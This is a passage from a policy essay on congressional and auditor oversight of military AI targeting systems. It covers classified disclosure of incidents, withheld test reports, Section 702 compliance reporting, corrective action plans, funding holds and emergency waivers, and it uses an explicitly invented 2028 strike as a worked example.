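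A better objection is that auditors can learn a lot about a model without understanding its inner workings. They can replay a past decision on a test copy, which they can't do with a human analyst's memory. Ordinary failures also explain much of what has gone wrong so far. At Minab, for example, discovering that two databases were not connected did not require understanding a neural network.

Deeks is still right about people who must judge a system before anyone uses it, since they cannot replay mistakes it has not yet made. But for reviewing past decisions, classification is the bigger obstacle, because it prevents the tests that would make the model easier to understand. Auditors therefore need the most complete version of the evidence, regardless of what the public receives.

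Deeks also calls for "radical transparency" about why the military uses AI and how it tests it. Patel thinks such explanations could be boilerplate. He also notes that laws requiring notice assume separate, identifiable actions, while a battlefield AI system may run all day. Sorting information by incident partly avoids this second problem, because an incident has a date, a place and a cause.

### The withdrawn test reports

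On 30 July 2026 the operational test office restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports on how well weapons performed in testing. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Department issues after a background check. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), these reports and a yearly GAO assessment are the public's main source of information on large weapons programmes. The office had already lost most of its civilian posts.

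The Department said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports' unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". That danger is real for future reports, but the explanation is hard to accept for the old ones, which any foreign intelligence service could have downloaded years ago.

The removal was also careless. According to POGO, the Department took down the links but left many files in place, and anyone with the right address could still open them on 17 August. POGO has since put copies on its own website. If the files were dangerous, the Department should have deleted them on the first day.

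Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They asked him to restore the reports immediately, reverse the staff cuts and answer 26 questions by 26 August, including what analysis had led to the removal. No reply seems to have become public.

The critics' legal argument is strong but not as simple as they suggest. Under Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, if the director sends Congress a classified or controlled report, Congress must also get a version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls", but the section doesn't mention the public. Congress added the words about controls in December 2022. Earlier that year, the office had moved many performance details into a restricted edition for officials and lawmakers, as Breaking Defense reported.

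Another section of the U.S. Code, 122a, requires the Department to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website "to the maximum extent practicable", except for information that the Secretary decides to withhold in the interest of national security. Greg Williams of POGO called the legal language "extraordinarily plain", but he did not address that exception in his published comments. The Department's statement, as reported, did not mention any decision by Hegseth to use the exception. If he made one, he should have to defend it for each report, because 25 years of test results are unlikely to be equally sensitive.

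The next annual report is due by 31 January 2027. A defence official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether the public will be able to read future reports (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*). If Congress receives the uncontrolled version that the law requires, any member could post it online. Public access matters for AI because the Senate defence bill would put the office that writes these reports in charge of testing targeting software in realistic conditions.

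### Reporting failures in a secret surveillance programme

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The collection includes messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI and other agencies can search these messages. Every year the government submits its rules for the programme to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and also reviews how agencies have followed them.

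This process has revealed serious failures. In an April 2022 opinion, the court described more than 278,000 FBI searches that broke the rules, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. The judges warned that they might sharply limit the number of FBI staff with access. The government released a redacted version of the opinion in May 2023. From this and other published documents, the public learned that the FBI had run searches on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026).

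In April 2024, Congress required FBI agents to record a reason for each search of an American's communications and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. It also required the Justice Department to audit the searches. That August, the Department's overseers found that FBI staff had been using a filter that narrowed existing results to one person, without counting its use as a search, recording reasons or getting approval. The Department switched off the filter in early 2025, and the court described it in an opinion that is now public in redacted form.

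The intelligence director published the 13th annual count of surveillance activity on 1 April 2026 (Collins, *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025*, 2026). The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had only one member left after the dismissals of January 2025, and its 2026 review of section 702 came out as a staff report. The staff found that FBI searches for Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that 98.5% of searches followed the rules (The Volokh Conspiracy, *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, 2026).

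Such figures leave out unlogged searches. If the FBI had run another 1,000 searches through an unlogged filter in 2025, each breaking the rule on recording reasons, the true compliance rate would have been about 87%. Nobody outside the government can calculate the true rate, because the court's latest opinion, signed on 17 March 2026, is secret. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says the opinion reportedly describes similar filters at the FBI, the National Security Agency and the CIA.

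The law gave the government 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. On 27 October the government was 44 days late, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Republican chair and Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for its release months earlier, without success. The government had published a fact sheet, dated eight days after the ruling, in which it claimed 98.9% compliance. The Justice Department's inspector general had reported a similar rate for an earlier period but could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

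Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, though the court's order lets collection continue until March 2027. Some members of Congress want to attach its renewal to the defence bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The same negotiators could then handle the renewal and the AI provisions together.

Years of published opinions have not obviously ruined the section 702 programme. Information from it appeared in almost two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings in 2025. This shows that an agency can admit thousands of violations and still do its work, but it is only weak evidence that disclosure is safe, because outsiders cannot know which targets changed their habits.

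But the agencies report to a court that can refuse to approve the rules. Nobody holds similar power over Maven, so the Department has less reason to report its failures. An AI audit would also have to check for the filter problem. If a contractor added a panel that ranked buildings without logging its rankings as "recommendations", the published error rate would exclude those rankings.

### Four audiences

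Auditors, committees, a few congressional leaders and the public need different amounts of detail, so it is normal practice to write a separate version for each. On 24 September 2026 GAO issued a classified report on munitions, and at first the public could see only its title, number and date, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Even the title, though, included the phrase "persistent shortages". GAO later published an unclassified version. Wyden took a similar approach to the secret surveillance opinion. In a public letter, Wyden (2026), he told colleagues that the court had found serious abuses, and he left a classified letter with the details in a secure Senate office.

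For an AI incident, the auditors should write the full account first and split it into separate facts. They then take each fact through these steps:

1. Ask what an adversary could do with the fact that it cannot do now. If the answer is nothing, publish it.
2. If publication would cause harm, look for a vaguer wording that still makes the failure clear, and publish that.
3. Give the precise fact to the committees, unless it would expose an exceptionally sensitive source or operation.
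4. Limit those exceptions to a few leaders, as the law already allows for some covert actions.
5. Set a date for reviewing every fact withheld from the public.

The public version would go through the same 30-day security review as other audit reports. If the auditors disagreed with an objection, the committees would see both arguments.

Agencies could still claim that almost every fact is exploitable. The law should therefore require them to tell the public at least the date of each incident, the number of civilians killed, whether AI was involved, and whether the fault has been repaired. The only exception should be an operation whose existence is secret, and even then the totals given to the committees should include the incident.

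### One incident in four versions

Suppose that on 9 May 2028 an AI system recommends a grain warehouse as a drone depot. Officers approve the target, and the strike kills 11 civilians. On 20 June auditors find two causes. The image model mistakes rows of covered pallets for drone crates in infrared pictures, and a language model translated a phone call about crop sprayers as one about attack drones. American spies had intercepted the call by tapping a phone in a friendly country's trade ministry.

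| Fact | Auditors | Committees | A few leaders | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike and deaths | All records | Date, place, 11 dead | Same as committees | Date, place, 11 dead |
| AI system | Name and exact version | Code letter, with the key kept separately | Same as committees | "An AI system" |
| Image fault | Pallets, infrared settings and test pictures | Misreads some stored goods in infrared | Same as committees | "A fault in recognising images" |
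| How often | The 9 wrong cases among 300 sampled | 9 of 300; true rate probably 1.4% to 5.6% | Same as committees | 9 of 300, or 3% |
| Phone call | Recording and both translations, without the owner's identity | A translation error contributed | Same, plus whose phone it was | "An error in other intelligence" |
| Repair | Test results for the new version | Dates and any missed deadline | Same as committees | Whether the repair is finished |

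The leaders would learn one fact that the auditors do not, because nobody needs to know who owned the phone to check a translation. The public version avoids the word "translation", which would suggest that someone had been listening to a call. It might read:

*On 9 May 2028 a US strike destroyed a grain warehouse and killed 11 civilians. An AI system had wrongly identified the building as a drone depot, and officers approved the strike. Independent auditors found the same image fault in 9 of 300 recommendations they checked. An error in other intelligence also contributed. The Department stopped using the image feature on 20 June and will not resume until it has repaired and retested it.*

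The committees would get a provisional warning on 20 June, the day of the discovery. After the 30-day security review, the public version would appear on 20 July, 72 days after the strike.

The Department could fairly object that even the phrase "a fault in recognising images" might reveal the weakness. Journalists may photograph burnt pallets in the ruins, and an enemy who compared those pictures with the phrase might guess the cause and start hiding weapons under grain sacks or stacking pallets as decoys. The Department can test this before publication by giving an AI model the draft summary and everything already public about the strike, then asking it for the likely cause. If the model identifies the pallets as the cause in several attempts out of ten, the auditors should use a vaguer phrase or wait until the feature is off every network.

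### Time limits and a bar on hiding mistakes

Reasons for secrecy expire at different rates. The fact that a phone was tapped may still be sensitive in 20 years, while a fault in a model may stop being sensitive once the military retires that version. The successor may have inherited the fault, so testers should first run the same pictures through it. If it passes, the technical details can be released. If it has the same fault, the details could stay secret for up to two years, after which the Secretary would have to sign a new justification for the committees each year to keep them secret.

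Officials can miss a deadline, as they did with the unreleased surveillance opinion. An AI law should therefore treat the auditors' public summary as unclassified, and let the auditors publish it, if the Department has not objected within 30 days. A president might challenge that rule as an intrusion on executive power. Under a 1976 resolution, the Senate Intelligence Committee can also vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The armed services committees could ask their chambers for the same procedure.

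President Obama's 2009 order on classified information barred officials from classifying anything to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. This rule is hard to enforce because it depends on the official's motive. An official who wants to hide a mistake can cite a danger to sources, and may believe it. A president can also replace the order at any time.

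Congress could instead write a rule based on content. It would bar anyone from classifying the fact that an AI system made an error, the number of civilians who died or the date by which the Department promised a repair, unless disclosure would reveal an operation whose existence is secret. An official could still classify the picture that fooled the software or the name of an informant. But anyone who withheld the number of deaths would have to show that the operation itself was secret, which an auditor could check without guessing at motives.

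## Making sure findings are acted on

In November 2026 the Pentagon failed its annual financial audit for the ninth year running. Days later, its own watchdog again ranked getting a clean audit among the Department's most pressing challenges (Sampson, 2026, *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities*). Auditors can evidently repeat a finding for years while the Department carries on much as before, although accounting for everything it owns is a huge job and nine failures do not prove that nobody tried. If the finding concerned a targeting system, each year of delay could lead to deaths.

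### From a recommendation to a cut in funds

The table lists what can follow a finding, from the weakest consequence to the strongest.

| Consequence | Who can impose it | What it costs a commander in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Any auditor | Nothing, unless someone acts on it |
| Duty to answer in writing | Congress, by law | Some staff time, and a signed record of any refusal |
| Corrective action plan | The Secretary, or the official the House bill would create | Engineers' and operators' time |
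| Restriction on use | The commander or the Secretary | Slower work on the restricted cases |
| Halt | The Secretary or the president, or Congress by law | Most of the speed the software provides |
| Cut in funds | Congress | Little at first, but it can delay the repair |

GAO's recommendations are not binding, but for years it has reported that agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of them within four years. That average mixes easy tasks, such as writing a charter, with hard ones. Four years is also a long time for software. If a developer replaced its model every six months, the Department would be eight versions further on by then.

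Federal law gives an agency 180 days to tell Congress and GAO what it has done about a recommendation. The Department must therefore respond to GAO's October study of its AI projects by 12 April 2027. Section 352 of the U.S. Senate defence bill, on the welfare of military dogs, is stricter. It would give the Air Force a year to carry out every recommendation in an inspector general's report on the subject or explain its refusal to the armed services committees. Section 321 would require similar explanations about GAO's advice on military exercises in the Pacific. Negotiators could extend this requirement to GAO's open recommendations on AI by adding a few lines.

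A corrective action plan should name the cause, the repair, the person responsible, the deadline and the test that will show whether the repair worked. It should also set out what operators do in the meantime, because they may have to use the faulty system for weeks.

The choice between restricting the software and halting it matters most to a commander. Suppose a campaign strikes 500 targets a day and auditors find that the software often misjudges walled compounds in towns, which make up 4% of the targets. Under a restriction, analysts would check those 20 targets by hand, which at two hours each would take five people working eight-hour shifts. A full halt could cut the campaign to about 50 targets a day, if Just Security is right that Maven let staff process ten times as many targets as before. Auditors should recommend the narrowest restriction that covers the fault, and a halt only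 when they cannot tell which cases it affects.

Officers are reluctant to order either during a war, so the Department could decide beforehand by writing a limit into each system's approval. If auditors found more than 2% of sampled targets wrong, for example, the approval would automatically narrow to cases that a second analyst had checked. The restriction would then take effect without an officer's order, and an officer would need a reason to lift it.

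### The House rule on continued use

The House Armed Services Committee's May draft comes close to an automatic halt. When a fault needs a Department-wide response, the draft requires a corrective action plan and "validation that the mitigation measures, if any, in such plan have been implemented" before anyone goes on using the system. Read strictly, this keeps the system out of service until someone has confirmed that the repairs were made.

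The draft doesn't name that person. The official, whom the Secretary chooses, could let the office that runs the software confirm its own work. The words "if any" leave another gap, because a plan with no mitigation measures leaves nothing to validate. The word "implemented" covers only whether engineers made the change, not whether it worked.

The rule also depends on how the official classifies the fault. For a programme-level fault, the draft requires only the responses the Secretary "considers appropriate", which could be none. An official under wartime pressure could keep a system running by classifying its fault as programme-level. The draft makes this more tempting because its incident section has no waiver, so a lower classification may be the only lawful way to keep using a system that commanders think they need.

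The programme office should make the repair, and the operational test office or the independent auditors should validate it. In the invented example of a system that mistook pallets for drone crates in 9 of 300 cases, the validators should run the repaired version on 300 new pictures, since the developer may have trained it on the old ones. If it makes no mistakes, its error rate is probably below about 1%.

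Some repairs need tests with people. If a repair adds image dates to a screen, a software check can confirm that the dates appear but not that officers read them. Validators would have to plant errors again and see how many officers catch. To detect an improvement from 70% to 85%, they would need about 120 planted errors before the change and 120 after it. That might take weeks, so they could allow restricted use once the software passes and lift the restriction after the second test.

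### What Congress can withhold

Congress has already tried to get information by withholding travel money from Secretary Hegseth. In December 2025 it added a provision to the fiscal 2026 defence bill to withhold about 25% of his travel budget until he handed over unedited video of strikes on alleged drug boats, Deseret News (2025) reported. Lawmakers also wanted copies of the Department's classified execute orders, the formal instructions to start operations, according to a summary by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats.

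Six months later the Senate Armed Services Committee was still asking for the videos. Section 354 of its fiscal 2027 bill would withhold 75% of the travel money for the Secretary's whole office until the committees received several items, including unredacted investigations, with supporting documents, of the Minab school strike and three strikes in Yemen. The Department's comptroller would have to report every 30 days on how much travel money the office had spent. Mediaite's *Senators Threaten to Freeze Pete Hegseth’s Travel Budget Over School Bombing Documents* relayed Politico's view that the larger limit suggests the earlier one had not produced the information.

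The earlier limit may not have had time to take effect. If the office spent its money evenly over the fiscal year, which starts in October, it would not have reached the 75% mark until the end of June 2026, about two weeks after the committee sent its new bill to the Senate. *Senate targets Hegseth’s travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack* reported that it was unclear how close Hegseth had come to the threshold. At the same rate, the office would reach the new limit around the end of December 2026, almost as soon as the bill could become law. The new limit would also stop travel by the deputy secretary and other staff. Reports differ on whether the House bill has a similar limit.

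Other sections of the Senate bill would withhold money over answers that Congress has awaited for years. Section 217 would withhold 10% of the travel money of the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the chief AI officer, until a working group gives a briefing required by the fiscal 2017 defence law. Section 219 would withhold 15% over a strategy that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2023 law and a report that senators requested the same year.

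Congress can apply more pressure by withholding programme money than by withholding travel money, but the Senate bill does this to speed up AI. Section 218 would let the Navy spend only 75% of its money for integrated combat systems until it had installed and demonstrated an AI data system on at least one destroyer. Congress could similarly withhold a quarter of a targeting system's budget until auditors confirmed that a problem had been fixed. The condition should exempt money for repairs and testing so that it doesn't delay the fix.

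A spending condition is weak without enforcement. In 2014 the Department sent five Taliban detainees from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. GAO concluded that the Department had broken the law by spending money on the transfer, but no official was prosecuted.

Threatening to block a nominee seems to have worked better in the boat-strike dispute. The Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee told Hegseth it would block one of Trump's nominees unless he produced the documents, and he eventually gave in. *Pentagon Pete Humiliated in Secret Standoff With His Own Party* (Rosciglione, 2026) attributes this account to The Washington Post, which cited two anonymous sources. This is only one case, and the travel limit may have helped.

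Senators can keep a post empty for a long time. Republicans let two nominations for the Pentagon's policy office stall for more than a year over policy disagreements, according to Report's *GOP set to block Trump Pentagon picks* (2026). But a hold can fail when the executive branch cares more about keeping its policy than filling the posts. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville delayed more than 400 military promotions for most of the year to protest the Pentagon's policy of paying for travel to obtain abortions. The Pentagon kept the policy, and the delays hurt officers who had nothing to do with it. To get AI findings acted on, senators should hold up a civilian nominee with authority over the system rather than military promotions.

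A subpoena often takes longer to get results than a hold. If an official refuses to comply, Congress can ask the Justice Department, which answers to the president, to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but the case can outlast the Congress that issued the subpoena. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, the former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after a settlement. Subpoenas to AI suppliers should work faster because companies have less basis for claiming executive privilege, though the Department could still object to the release of classified material.

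Hearings take the least effort and can be arranged within days. They work best when a committee already has a document that an official would rather not discuss, such as an overdue corrective action plan. No published success rate like GAO's seems to exist for hearings, holds, subpoenas or funding limits, so committees have to judge them from cases like these.

### Waivers in an emergency

Any rule that can halt a system needs an exception for emergencies. For example, the crew of a ship under missile attack should not have to switch off a defensive system because it sometimes misidentifies fishing boats.

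Several waivers elsewhere in the two bills could serve as models. The House draft would let the Secretary exempt a particular quantum computer from a validation rule, with notice and a justification to the defence committees within 15 days afterwards. The Senate bill would ban certain foreign-linked cars from military bases but let the Secretary delegate the waiver power to commanders, with notice within 30 days. It would also require notice 15 days before any waiver for a university that wants contracts with certain foreign entities, and would normally limit that waiver to one year.

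None of these would suit a targeting system in a war. The air campaign in Iran lasted 40 days, so a 30-day notice could have reached the committees when three-quarters of the campaign was over. Giving 15 days' advance notice would be just as impractical for a commander under attack.

A better rule would let the commander waive a halt and keep the system running for up to 72 hours. After that, only the Secretary could extend the waiver, personally and in writing, for 30 days at a time. The auditors and the armed services committees would be told of each decision within 48 hours. At the Iran war's opening pace, the military would strike about 1,500 targets in 72 hours, so even the commander's waiver should carry a condition. For example, a second analyst could check each affected recommendation against a recent image.

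Waivers can also become permanent through repeated renewal. Congress could end them after three extensions, or about three months, unless validators have confirmed the repair. Even if a president resisted that limit, the required notifications would still give the committees a dated record of who had accepted the risk.

### How oversight wears down

An administration can avoid acting on an auditor's findings without openly defying the auditor. It can remove the person who would follow up, leave the post empty, let deadlines pass, or give the work to an office that does not want it.

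The dismissals of January 2025 show how weak the legal protection for inspectors general is. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and Trump gave no such reasons. *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* (Shane, 2025) reported that those dismissed included Robert Storch at the Defense Department and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs. Storch and seven others sued. Judge Ana Reyes found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate them, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. On that reasoning, the law can make a president explain a dismissal but can do little more than delay it.

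That autumn Hegseth announced limits on anonymous and repeat complaints to inspectors general, and the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports them. Lawmakers from both parties feared these moves would discourage whistleblowers, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025).

In November 2026, however, Storch's successor, Platte Moring, opened an audit of Pentagon awards to defence start-ups. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks* describes how lawmakers had asked for an inquiry in August, after reports that companies linked to the president's sons had received $3.2 billion in government support. The audit covers start-ups in general, and the family denies wrongdoing. A president who dismisses one inspector general does not thereby determine what the next one will examine,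 so outsiders should watch which audits the office opens and whether it publishes the results.

Audits can also continue while the top post is vacant. The Department had no Senate-confirmed inspector general from January 2016 until late 2022, under three presidents, but acting inspectors general kept publishing audits. Vacancies do more harm on a board that needs a quorum. The nuclear safety board, for example, could no longer issue recommendations after it lost its quorum.

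Missed deadlines are the easiest sign to check, because the law sets the dates. The operational test office's annual report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Department's common method for assessing AI models is due by June. A report may be late only because the office is short of staff, but an office without enough staff to report on time probably cannot follow up on its findings either.

Reorganisation is harder to judge because it can be a sensible response to failure. The House draft's cybersecurity section has a useful safeguard. The Secretary could not move or abolish a function until 15 days after notifying the defence committees, and would have to send them a map of who was responsible before and after the change. Congress could apply the same rule to the Responsible AI office and also require a list of open audit findings, naming the person who would take over each one.

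In September 2026 Representative Jason Crow, a senior Democrat on the House armed services and intelligence committees, said he had learned from public reports that Hegseth was investigating leaks about weapons stocks. Some of the highest-ranking officers had taken polygraph tests, according to CBS News' *Rep. Jason Crow says Congress hasn't been briefed on Hegseth leak investigation*. Protecting those secrets is legitimate, as Crow accepted, but an officer who has just taken a polygraph test may hesitate to speak frankly to an auditor, even one entitled to ask.

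| What is happening | Warning sign that an outsider could see |
|---|---|
| Dismissal | An inspector general leaves and no member of Congress has received a notice with reasons |
| Vacancy | A board lacks a quorum, or a post has had no nominee for more than 210 days, the usual limit for an acting official |
| Missed deadline | The date passes with neither a public version nor a letter explaining the delay |
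| Reorganisation | An office moves down a level or disappears, and nobody is named to take over its open findings |
| Fewer audits | The inspector general's announcements of new projects stop mentioning AI |
| Lower classification | Reported AI incidents rise while the number needing a Department-wide response falls |
| Waivers that never end | The same waiver appears in successive reports to Congress |

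The public should be able to see the incident figures because the House draft requires an unclassified annual report, with a classified annex if needed. A fall in Department-wide cases could mean that the software has improved, which outsiders should check against the auditors' grades where those are public. Waivers for secret systems will often appear only in the annex, so the public would have to rely on committee members to say if the list is getting longer.
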